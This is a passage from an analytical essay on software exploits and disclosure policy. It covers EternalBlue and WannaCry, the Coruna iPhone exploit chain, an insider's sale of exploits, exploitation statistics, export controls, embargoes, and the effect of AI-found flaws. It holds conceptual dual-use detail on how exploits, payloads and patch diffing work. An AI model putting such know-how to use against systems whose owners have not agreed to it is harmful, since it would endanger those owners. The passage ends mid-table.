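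In April 2014, just after the Heartbleed flaw became public, the internet company Cloudflare doubted that anyone could use it to steal a server's private key. If attackers could, many websites would have to replace their keys, so Cloudflare put a vulnerable server online and invited people to try. A programmer named Fedor Indutny got the key within hours, after sending at least 2.5 million requests, and Cloudflare began replacing its customers' keys. An attacker could have used the same code to steal the key from a bank's vulnerable server.

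Software makers often need a working exploit as proof that a flaw is serious, because people can argue about a mere description for a long time. PHP's maintainers knew about the weakness behind PHP2Shell for two years without treating it as urgent. Companies also hire penetration testers, who attack a client's network with the client's permission to see which machines they can break into and whether anyone notices. Many of them use Metasploit, a free collection of exploits.

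An exploit usually has one part that takes control of the machine and another, the payload, that does what the exploit's user wants. Researchers who demonstrate a flaw traditionally make the payload open the calculator program. A criminal can keep the rest of the exploit and replace that payload with ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can demand money to restore them.

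Exploits used for attack and defence do differ somewhat. A demonstration has to work only once, on one version of the software, while an attacker wants an exploit that works on many versions and doesn't crash the target. Code that hides from antivirus programs is also some evidence of bad intentions, though penetration testers use it too. But the most important difference between a test and a crime is whether the machine's owner agreed to it, which can't be determined from the code.

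### Centrifuges and germs

Governments have long controlled dual-use goods such as the gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. A country has to make each centrifuge from special materials or buy it, and inspectors can count them. An exploit, by contrast, is a file that anyone can copy for free, so its theft can go unnoticed, like the theft of a secret key.

An attacker who uses an exploit may also give the target a copy of it, because the exploit has to reach the target's machine and the target may be recording the traffic. The security firm Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group linked to China had begun using versions of NSA tools in March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have rebuilt the tools from traffic it captured during an attack.

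The risk of an exploit being captured grows with use, as it does for a decryption key. If each use carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of capture, a spy who used the exploit 20 times would have about a 2% chance of losing it, while a criminal who used it 5,000 times would have a more than 99% chance. This is a good reason to save an expensive exploit for a few important targets, at least until the maker repairs the flaw.

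Once the owner of a machine installs a patch, the exploit no longer works on that machine, whereas nothing similar protects a city from a bomb. But the exploit still works on unpatched machines, and some owners never install the patch. The side that holds the exploit usually has many unpatched machines of its own, because it runs the same software as the enemy. This problem led American officials to the idea of NOBUS.

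An exploit is more like a dangerous germ than a centrifuge. A germ sample is cheap to grow, an infected victim also has a sample, a vaccine protects only those who get it, and the germ can infect the laboratory staff who keep it. Exploits are easier to deal with in one respect, because a phone maker can send a patch to a billion people within days.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for the part of Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It used a flaw in how Windows shortened a certain kind of faulty list. Windows stores the list's length as a number with an upper and a lower half, but it updated only the lower half.

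An attacker could send a list with a stated length of 65,536 bytes but only 65,373 usable bytes. Windows should have replaced the first number with the second, but it updated only the lower half of the stored value. The upper half still represented 65,536, so the recorded length became the sum, 130,909. Windows then reserved enough memory for the short list but copied data as if the list were twice as long. The excess overwrote adjacent memory, and the attacker could use this to run commands without a password.

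The Washington Post reported in May 2017, citing former officials, that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had gathered a remarkable amount of intelligence with it. After learning that the exploit had been stolen, the agency reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a patch on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April.

WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It was a ransomware worm, which spread from each infected computer to others without anyone having to open an attachment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least a third of the National Health Service's trusts, which run hospitals and other services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

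The worm had its own hidden stop mechanism. Before spreading, it tried to contact a long, meaningless web address that nobody had registered, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address for about $11 to study the worm and found that he had stopped most of the outbreak.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. According to the US and British governments, Russian military intelligence had hidden it in an update of a Ukrainian accounting program. It made computers unusable and spread far beyond Ukraine, to companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House later estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

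The NSA is only partly to blame for this damage. NotPetya also stole passwords from the memory of infected machines and used them to log in to others, including patched ones, so it would have done a lot of damage even without EternalBlue. WannaCry depended much more on the exploit, but anyone who had installed the March patch was safe from it. A skilled attacker could also have found the flaw by comparing the patched and unpatched versions of Windows.

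The leak gave the attackers a tested exploit from one of the most skilled agencies in the world, without their having to develop it themselves, and WannaCry appeared only four weeks later. Hospitals found it much harder to keep up, partly because they had old equipment and couldn't restart every computer whenever Microsoft issued a patch.

### Coruna

The exploits in Coruna changed hands without any public leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit that took over iPhones when their users visited a web page. Apple protects the iPhone in layers, so a single flaw is seldom enough, and attackers have to link several exploits into a chain. A typical chain in the kit did the following:

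1. It used a flaw in WebKit, the software that displays web pages, to gain a foothold in the browser.
2. It got around a check that stops programs from jumping to unapproved code.
3. It escaped from the sandbox, a closed-off area that keeps the browser away from the rest of the phone.
4. It took control of the kernel, the core of the operating system.
5. It defeated a last layer of protection around the kernel's memory.

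The Coruna kit had 23 exploits in five complete chains because its developers kept replacing exploits that Apple's repairs had disabled. Together, the exploits covered iPhone software from version 13, released in September 2019, to version 17.2.1, released in December 2023. The kit checked the phone's model and software version, then sent the matching exploits. It stopped if the user was browsing privately or had turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's setting for people at high risk, presumably because such users were more likely to notice the attack or be protected from it.

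In February 2025, Google captured parts of the kit while a customer of a commercial surveillance company was using it against carefully chosen targets. That summer, Google found the same kit on many hacked Ukrainian websites, which sent it only to selected iPhone users in one area. Google attributed this campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put the kit on many fake financial websites, where it attacked any vulnerable iPhone, regardless of the user's location.

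The criminals' payload searched victims' notes for phrases such as "bank account" and had modules for stealing from 18 apps, most of them cryptocurrency wallets. Its log messages were in Chinese, but the exploits came with detailed notes in native English, so the criminals had probably changed the payload and kept the expensive exploits. In one case they installed a debugging version that left the developers' code names readable, which is how Google learned the name Coruna.

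Apple had already patched all of the flaws when Google saw the kit in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026). The kit still worked on older software, and CISA ordered US federal agencies to patch three of the flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not establish how the kit had spread, but thought its spread suggested an active market for "second hand" exploits.

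### Trenchant, Williams and Operation Zero

Google didn't name the surveillance company or say who wrote Coruna. In March 2026, TechCrunch cited unnamed former employees of L3Harris who said that the contractor's hacking division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. They were in a position to know, but outsiders can't check their account. Two of Coruna's exploits also used flaws exploited in an earlier spying campaign, Operation Triangulation. Shared flaws are weaker evidence of a common author than shared code, since two teams can exploit the same flaw.

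Peter Williams, who ran Trenchant, stole at least eight exploit components over three years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The components were meant for sale only to the US government and selected allies, but he sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. In the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the prosecutor claimed that the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams admitted causing his employer an estimated $35 million in losses, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026).

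CyberScoop reported that the broker described itself as serving several customers, including the Russian government. The US Treasury identified it as Operation Zero and sanctioned it on the day of the sentencing. The Treasury said Operation Zero had then sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user, but did not name the user.

These accounts may describe one chain of events, in which Williams sold Coruna to Operation Zero, which passed it to Russian spies. But Coruna appears in neither the plea nor the sanctions, and this chain doesn't explain how a surveillance company's customer was using the kit before Google saw it in Ukraine. The court case does prove the narrower point that one trusted insider could sell tools reserved for the US and its allies, however hard they would have been for an outsider to steal.

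### How many flaws become weapons

The available counts suggest that attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. This suggests that finding a serious flaw is not more or less the same as making a weapon, despite examples like EternalBlue and Coruna. If it were, AI tools that find flaws by the thousand would be arming criminals on an enormous scale.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used data from his employer, the security firm VulnCheck. He collected 1,061 flaws discovered with the help of AI and found evidence that attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers all disclosed flaws, whether or not AI helped find them. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports Google's main figures, which are 141 exploited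 flaws between January and August 2026 and an exploitation rate of 0.23%, or about one flaw in 431. The security company Rapid7 (2026) counted only severe flaws.

| Count | Period in 2026 | Exploited flaws | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, AI-found flaws | to June | 14 | 1,061 AI-found flaws | 1.3% |
| Garrity, all flaws | January to June | 495 | flaws published in the same months | 1.4% |
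| Help Net Security, on Google's count | January to August | 141 | flaws disclosed in the same months | 0.23% |
| Rapid7 | April to June | 40 | 8,539 severe flaws | 0.47% |

Garrity's count is so much higher than Google's largely because he accepts evidence from more places. In his data, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw, and several of them specialise in add-ons for WordPress websites. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable machines as bait, which recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws. Only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Bait machines are good at detecting attackers who try every address on the internet, but they won't detect a spy who attacks one ministry.

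Google has incident responders who investigate break-ins at large organisations. In its review of zero-days in 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it combined its own research with reliable public reports, and warned that its figures might not cover all zero-day attacks.

These counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. They also rely on CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue, and 11 of Coruna's 23 exploits had no CVE number in Google's list. Cloud companies often repair flaws in their own services without requesting a number, and the catalogue has no standard label for flaws found by AI. The count of AI-found flaws is therefore also too low, and the true exploitation rate could be higher or lower than 1.3%.

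Garrity concludes that attackers use AI-found flaws about as often as any others, but his two percentages aren't quite comparable. The 1.4% covers every flaw that attackers were first seen using in those six months, including flaws published years earlier. The rate for newly published flaws alone must be lower, so AI-found flaws may be somewhat more attractive to attackers than the comparison suggests. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

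Another difficulty is that many of the AI-found flaws had been public for less than 80 days, while half of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data took longer than that after publication to show evidence of an attack. Garrity could trace only 126 of Anthropic's thousands of findings from Project Glasswing to published CVE numbers, and attackers had used one of those. That low rate is reassuring about the 126 but is very weak evidence about the rest, most of which the public, including most attackers, had not yet heard of.

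He was right that the evidence up to June didn't support the more alarming predictions, but later evidence gives them more support. PHP2Shell drew millions of attack attempts. In November Google reported finding a server on which software called exploit_agent compared websites' old and new code, worked out what each patch had repaired, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google said it had never before seen attackers use AI to find flaws and exploit them without human help.

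### Why attackers ignore most flaws

An attacker has to expect a flaw to bring in at least as much as it costs to exploit. Suppose a criminal group makes $1,000 from each company it breaks into, and building a dependable exploit takes $50,000 of work. The group breaks even after 50 break-ins. A flaw in a remote-access device that 10,000 companies have connected to the internet is an excellent prospect, but a flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit, on an unusual configuration, might never reach 50.

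Google similarly defines a high-risk flaw as one that attackers can exploit reliably and on a wide scale, without major obstacles, its analyst Kelli Vanderlee told Greig (2026), in *Google*. Attackers also tend to target software that lets them reach many machines. Website-building software such as WordPress accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data.

Attackers don't need many flaws. Once they have a way in, another adds little, and a criminal group has only so many people to handle its victims. Garrity found that about 200 flaws published in the first half of 2026 came under attack within a month, much as in 2024 and 2025, although the number of published flaws had risen sharply. This is probably the best evidence against the claim that discovering a flaw creates a weapon, because attacks should have risen with discoveries if a shortage of known flaws had been holding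 attackers back.

Attackers do exploit the best finds quickly, though. An AI research agent built by the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let strangers run commands without logging in. Google saw one group of attackers use it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that half of the flaws Google thought AI had found let an attacker run commands remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws.

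Google thinks AI-found flaws seem more dangerous than others mainly because researchers point AI at important systems, rather than because AI has a special talent for finding dangerous flaws. Google's own risk ratings also show a smaller difference. AI-found flaws were more often rated medium than low risk, but only about 3% of either group was rated above medium.

Many attackers prefer *n-days*, flaws that already have a patch, because they can use the patch to find the flaw. According to Google's figures, attackers exploited an average of about 10.5 flaws a month in 2025, including 8 zero-days, and about 18 a month in 2026, including 11 zero-days. If the two sets of figures are comparable, exploited n-days rose from about 2.5 a month to about 7.

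The low exploitation rate could therefore rise even if people found no more flaws than they do now. If AI cut the cost of a reliable exploit from $50,000 to $500, the criminal group in the example could profit from a single break-in, and thousands of flaws it now ignores would be worth exploiting.

Harm can also be large even when the rate is low. Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August 2026, and at a rate of 0.23%, attackers would use about 25 of them. If one of those were another EternalBlue, it could easily do more damage than the rest combined.

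### Controlling exploits at the border

Governments have tried to control the export of exploits, as they do with other dual-use goods. The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty countries, including the US, Russia and most of Europe, to license exports of weapons and sensitive technology. Each country writes and enforces its own rules. In December 2013 the members added an entry on "intrusion software", mainly because European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

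The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then either take or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. The second half of that definition describes what most exploits do. The members controlled the systems for producing, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They didn't control the software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop wasn't breaking the law.

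Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology, because explaining to a foreign company how to exploit a flaw in its product could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement the entry in 2015, Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of export licences, some of them just so its own engineers in different countries could discuss a bug. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal risk, although the contest's purpose was to get flaws repaired.

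The Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't control public information, so a researcher could have avoided needing an export licence by publishing an exploit for everyone, including criminals, instead of sending it privately to the company that could fix the flaw.

The US dropped its proposal and went back to negotiate, taking along technical experts such as Katie Moussouris. In December 2017 the members agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to attacks. The new wording defines disclosure as reporting a flaw to those responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, in order to get it repaired. The US put its own version into effect in 2022.

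The amendment was a clear improvement because it makes the rule depend on who receives an exploit and why, which is mostly what separates defence from attack. It also makes the rule easier to abuse, since a seller can lie about a buyer's purpose more easily than a centrifuge exporter can disguise a shipment.

Export rules work best on companies with offices, employees and a reputation to protect. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan firm that had sold spyware to several repressive governments, after which it needed approval for each sale outside Europe. The rules would have done much less to stop the Shadow Brokers or Williams, who were already breaking more serious laws. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but a Russian broker still advertised that it sold exploits to the Russian government.

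## Whether to disclose, withhold or publish a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw can tell the maker, tell everyone or tell no one. This choice tests the fourth premise of the argument against hidden routes, that people who don't know of a route can't defend against it and its holder can't have it repaired without losing it. A finder who tells the maker usually gets the flaw repaired, but users don't know about it until the patch is ready. A finder who tells everyone informs criminals as well as users. A finder who tells no one can keep using the flaw, and so can anyone else who finds it.

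### Why researchers began publishing everything

In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. The US government responded by funding a coordination centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers reported flaws to CERT, which told the software's makers and kept the details private. Many makers then did nothing for months or years, because repairs cost money and they faced no penalty for ignoring a private report.

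In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list whose subscribers published complete details of flaws, often with working exploits. This practice became known as *full disclosure*. It embarrassed software makers into fixing their products, and administrators who read the list could turn off a faulty program without waiting for a patch.

Makers hated it when researchers published flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and argued that researchers who published exploit code were giving instructions to people who write worms. Some makers also tried to silence researchers. In 2005 Michael Lynn resigned from his job at a security company so that he could show a conference how an attacker might take over Cisco's routers. Cisco had patched the flaw months earlier without making clear how serious it was. The company had the pages of his talk torn out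 of the conference handbook and took him to court.

### From report to advisory

Most researchers now practise *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker first and the public later. It usually goes like this:

1. The finder sends the maker a private description of the flaw, preferably with a small exploit that proves it is real, and says when he intends to publish.
2. The maker reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.
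3. Programmers write a fix and test it.
4. The maker releases the patch with an advisory, which lists the affected versions and suggests what people who can't install the patch should do instead.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, either at once or after a delay.

The period of secrecy before publication is called an *embargo*. It works best when few people have to keep the secret. Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in most modern processors, needed repairs from chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies. These groups learned of the flaws from June 2017 onwards and planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed strange changes to the Linux kernel and worked out much of the secret, so the companies had to announce the flaws six days early.

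Coordinated disclosure also assumes that the maker wants the flaw repaired, which may not be true of a backdoor. When Andres Freund found the xz backdoor, he told the people who run the large Linux distributions, and then the public. He didn't report it to the xz project because someone inside the project had apparently planted it.

### What a deadline does

A maker can still ignore a report if it expects the finder to wait forever. Since 2014, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in Google's and other companies' products, has therefore given makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker misses the deadline, the team publishes the flaw anyway.

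The deadline only works if makers believe it will be enforced. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, despite Microsoft's request to wait. Microsoft complained, with some justice, that customers would suffer for the sake of a principle. Project Zero soon added a grace period of 14 days for makers with a patch on the way. By 2020 makers were fixing 97.7% of the flaws the team reported within 90 days, according to a Project Zero statement quoted by Security Magazine. The team credits its policy with much faster fixes, but the figure isn't compared with one for similar flaws reported without a deadline.

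From 2021, Project Zero also gave users time to install patches. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a maker released a patch within 90 days, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details. A flaw patched on day 47 would be published on day 77.

In July 2025 Project Zero announced that it would start telling the public about each report within about a week, naming the maker, the product and the date the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). Willis was worried about what he called the upstream patch gap. A chip maker may fix its software, but a phone's owner is safe only when the phone's manufacturer has included the fix in an update and the owner has installed it. With early notice, the phone manufacturer knows to ask the chip maker about a fix.

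The notice also tells attackers that a flaw exists. Willis said this would not help them because the team would release no technical details before the deadline. He is probably right for a product as large as Windows, where a product name narrows the search very little. But in Anil Madhavapeddy's experiment with OCaml, a rough description was enough for his AI agents to find a flaw, which suggests that a notice about a small program could help attackers. Bruce Schneier wrote in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier on Security, 2025) that he had mixed feelings.

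### Why a patch informs attackers

Keeping the technical details of a flaw secret after a patch comes out gives users limited protection, because the patch contains most of them. Suppose a program copies a visitor's name into a space that holds 64 characters, but doesn't check the name's length first. The maker adds a check and releases the new version. An attacker uses a tool to compare the two versions and finds that one part out of ten thousand has changed. That part now rejects names longer than 64 characters, so the attacker can infer that the old version accepts them, and sends a 200-character name to every machine that hasn't installed the patch.

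Attackers have used patches to work out exploits for decades, and part of the work was automated long before language models. In 2008 David Brumley and colleagues built a system that generated exploits for five Microsoft programs from their patches, mostly within minutes. But it handled only certain kinds of flaw, and skilled people still needed days or weeks to write exploits for many others.

The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day embargo rested on four assumptions, The Decoder reported: that this delay exists, that the finder is probably alone, that anyone else who finds the flaw will also take their time, and that the maker has a comfortable head start. He thinks AI has made all four false. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes for Project Zero that "a reasonable, though imperfect, model" is to assume that no time passes between a patch and an exploit.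 The exploit_agent software that Google found in November worked from patches.

A patch protects the people who install it but, for a while, endangers those who don't. Many large organisations delay on purpose. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* explains that they test updates first because they can't risk breaking the systems they depend on. Other users are careless, and some older devices can't take updates at all.

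### How the US government decides

An intelligence agency that finds a zero-day has a stronger reason than most finders to withhold it. The US government reviews such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" are the competing interests of different agencies. Officials set it up around 2010 and kept it secret for several years. The White House published its current charter in November 2017, the same year as the WannaCry attack.

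An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public and the maker submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. Any agency with an interest can then argue for disclosing the flaw or keeping it secret. An Equities Review Board decides. Its members come from ten departments and agencies, including the CIA, the Department of Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury, and a White House official chairs it. The board seeks a consensus and votes if it can't reach one. An agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision at least once a year.

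The charter lists what the board should weigh. The defensive factors are how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find and use the flaw, how much harm would follow, and whether users would install a patch. The factors on the other side are what intelligence or criminal evidence the flaw can provide and whether there is another way to get it. The board also considers the damage to relations with companies and allies if they learn that the government knew about the flaw.

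The normal procedure has large exceptions. An agency can keep a flaw out of it because of an agreement with a foreign partner or private supplier, or because of a sensitive operation, though it still has to report the flaw to the chair. After the FBI paid an outside company to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone in 2016, it said that it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. A government can therefore avoid deciding whether to disclose a flaw by buying the use of it without the details of how it works.

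Officials have published very little about the results of these reviews. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. It didn't say how long it had used them before disclosing them, or how valuable the rest were. The flaw behind EternalBlue would count as disclosed by this measure, although the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft only after the exploit was stolen.

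Congress required yearly figures starting in 2019. According to the first public figures, released in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Of these, 29 were new to the board and 10 had been held back in earlier years. The ten are evidence against a strong reading of the fourth premise, since a holder sometimes discloses a flaw it had decided to keep. But the figures leave out how many flaws the board kept, so outsiders can't tell whether the 39 were most of the total or a small fraction.

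### A test for withholding

As a rough rule, the board can justify withholding a flaw for a year only if the benefit of doing so exceeds p × u × L. Here p is the chance that another party finds the flaw within that year, u is the chance that a party who finds it will use it to attack, and L is the loss that disclosure would have prevented.

RAND's rediscovery rate gives p = 5.7%. The other two inputs, u = 50% and L = $1 billion, are invented. The threshold is then 0.057 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $28.5 million. An official who keeps such a flaw secret is implicitly claiming that a year's access is worth more than $28.5 million.

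| Case | p | u | L | Bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.7% | 50% | $1 billion | $28.5 million |
| Finders rarely attack | 5.7% | 5% | $1 billion | $2.85 million |
| A loss as large as NotPetya's | 5.7% | 50% | $10 billion | $285 million |
| The yearly rate becomes a monthly one | 51% | 50% | $1 billion | $255 million |

The bar differs by a factor of a hundred between the second and third rows, although p is the same in both. People who argue about withholding focus mostly on rediscovery because that is the input researchers have measured, but the unmeasured inputs matter just as much.

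The loss L is also easy to overstate. A patch protects only the people who install it, and WannaCry's victims hadn't installed theirs. If a flaw could cause $2 billion of damage, and half of that would fall on people who would have ignored the patch, L is $1 billion. Disclosure can also cause damage by showing attackers where to look.

L also depends on whose losses are counted. An American official who counted only American losses might lower both L and the bar by nine-tenths, while the rest of the world carried most of the risk.

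A subtler problem with comparing the RAND figure to u is that the figure leaves out finders who keep a flaw secret, and they are the most likely to use it in an attack. The test requires the chance that such a finder will discover the flaw, which nobody has measured.

p has almost certainly risen since 2017. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says that the company's reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. That doesn't make p fifteen times as large, because people also send in many more reports overall. The developers of OpenSSH, the most widely used version of the SSH login program, have more direct evidence. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) says that they have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently find a bug that AI tools had already identified, and that they now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. An agency that used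 the RAND rate in 2020 when it decided to keep a flaw secret should redo the calculation.

### Laws that make companies tell the government

A government can also learn about flaws by requiring companies to report them. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them. Few makers can write and test a patch that quickly, so the ministry will often have details of a flaw before a patch exists. The rule also forbids people from sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the maker.

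The authorities enforced the rule within months. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found Log4Shell, an extremely serious flaw in a program that much business software uses to keep logs. Following the ordinary standards of coordinated disclosure, he reported it to the American foundation that maintains the program. But the ministry suspended a partnership with his employer for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

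In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry shared the reports it received with other bodies, including one that belongs to China's main civilian intelligence service. A year earlier, Microsoft had suggested that the rule was probably one reason Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits that explanation, but outsiders can't trace a particular attack to a particular report.

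The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report a flaw only if they learn that someone is actively exploiting it. They must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. The reports go through a single platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

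In October 2023, dozens of security specialists objected in an open letter that dozens of government agencies would have access to a live collection of unpatched flaws. Thieves would want it, and the governments' own spies might too. *Keys Under Doormats* made the same objection to storing the authorities' keys in one place.

Legislators responded by controlling who sees a report and when. The national team that receives it can delay passing it to other countries' teams for good security reasons, and in exceptional cases ENISA at first gets only general information about the product and the exploit. These safeguards limit circulation more than they limit what a recipient may do with the information, so they protect better against theft of the reports than against recipients using them for spying.

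The European collection should still be a much less attractive target than the Chinese one. It contains only flaws that some attacker already has, whereas the Chinese rule also covers flaws known only to the maker and the finder. The difference is smaller for a flaw that one spy agency has used against a few people, because criminals would also want it, as Coruna's history shows.

### A head start for defenders

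Anthropic tried to give defenders more time in another way, by restricting the tool that finds the flaws. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it let only members of Project Glasswing use the model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and JPMorgan Chase among them. Members were to find and repair flaws in their own and other important software before attackers had a model as good.

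In early results, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one Firefox release, more than ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had caught in a previous release. The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* also breaks down the roughly 23,000 possible flaws from the scan of open-source projects. Claude Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Anthropic and outside security firms checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, though they confirmed the severity of only 62.4%.

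By then maintainers had received 1,596 findings, or about 7% of the total. Someone has to check each finding, write to the maintainer and wait for a repair, and each step was slower than the search. By 9 November, Anthropic had been credited with finding 442 published flaws, about 0.5% of the year's total, according to VulnCheck figures reported in *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Schneier doubted that restricting access to Mythos gained much time. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, published on Schneier on Security in mid-May, he pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. The company Aisle had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models. He also suspected that Anthropic was taking credit for a restriction it had to impose anyway, because Mythos was too expensive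 to run for everyone.

If that comparison is right, the head start lasted about five weeks, less than half of the 90 days that makers then expected to have for repairing a single flaw. Mozilla's 271 repairs are permanent, so an attacker who got a similar model in May could no longer find those flaws in an up-to-date copy of Firefox. The benefit went to partners that could repair flaws quickly. A volunteer who maintains a small program got a list of problems but had the same deadline as everyone else.

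### One hundred thousand flaws

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reported that in June 2026 FIRST, an international association of incident responders, expected about 66,000 flaws to be published that year. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 by 13 November. Cornelißen cites another count of 97,664 as of the morning of 14 November, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

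These totals don't reflect only how many flaws people are discovering. Epoch AI (2026) notes that organisations differ greatly in what they report, and that the Linux project began assigning catalogue numbers to thousands of fixes in 2024. Some cataloguers have also been adding old flaws they had missed. But changes in record-keeping can't plausibly explain most of the increase, since software makers' own patch releases have grown even faster. Microsoft fixed around 100 flaws a month in 2025, according to Hackaday. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes October's record release, and Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 more in November.

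After a maker fixes a flaw, customers still have to install the patch, and large ones have to test it first. Hendrix and Faler (2026) note in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found. Most organisations can't do that, so they have to choose which flaws to patch first. According to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for patching in June and recommended starting with flaws that attackers already use and with machines exposed to the internet. The agency still sets short deadlines for the worst cases. In November, it gave federal agencies three days to deal with a flaw that let strangers log in to some servers by typing any sufficiently long password.

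Open-source maintainers have to handle reports before there are any patches. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, ended its cash rewards for bugs in January because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team. Stanley (2026), a maintainer and coordinator for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their procedures were "bursting at the seams". He blamed part of the strain on having to handle every report in private. Under an embargo, only a few trusted people may work on a repair, and in most open-source projects they are already the busiest.

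In mid-November a run of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the NSA and the Federal Aviation Administration, whose network failure stopped flights across the US for more than four hours. Many people blamed hurried patching. Senator Mark Warner said there was "good reason to believe" this was the cause. In *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Singh quotes former White House official Anne Neuberger, who suspects hurried patching caused the NSA's outage.

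The evidence is good for only one of these cases. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the NSA's outage to the patching that followed the PHP alert and left some systems unable to restart properly. Microsoft traced its failure partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. JPMorgan mentioned a software bug and Apple mentioned an internal update, but neither was necessarily related to security. Still, the NSA's case shows why a careful organisation might want to wait a few days before installing a patch, although waiting has become more dangerous.

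Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, said in November that he saw signs of a peak in AI-prompted patches. Other projects may reach their peak much later, because Linux is among the programs most thoroughly searched for flaws.

### Thirty days or ninety

Two of the most influential finders of flaws decided that month to shorten their embargoes. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that Project Zero has abolished the extra 30 days for installing patches and will publish on a fixed day whether or not a patch exists.

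| Rule | If the patch comes on day 47 | If the patch comes on day 83 |
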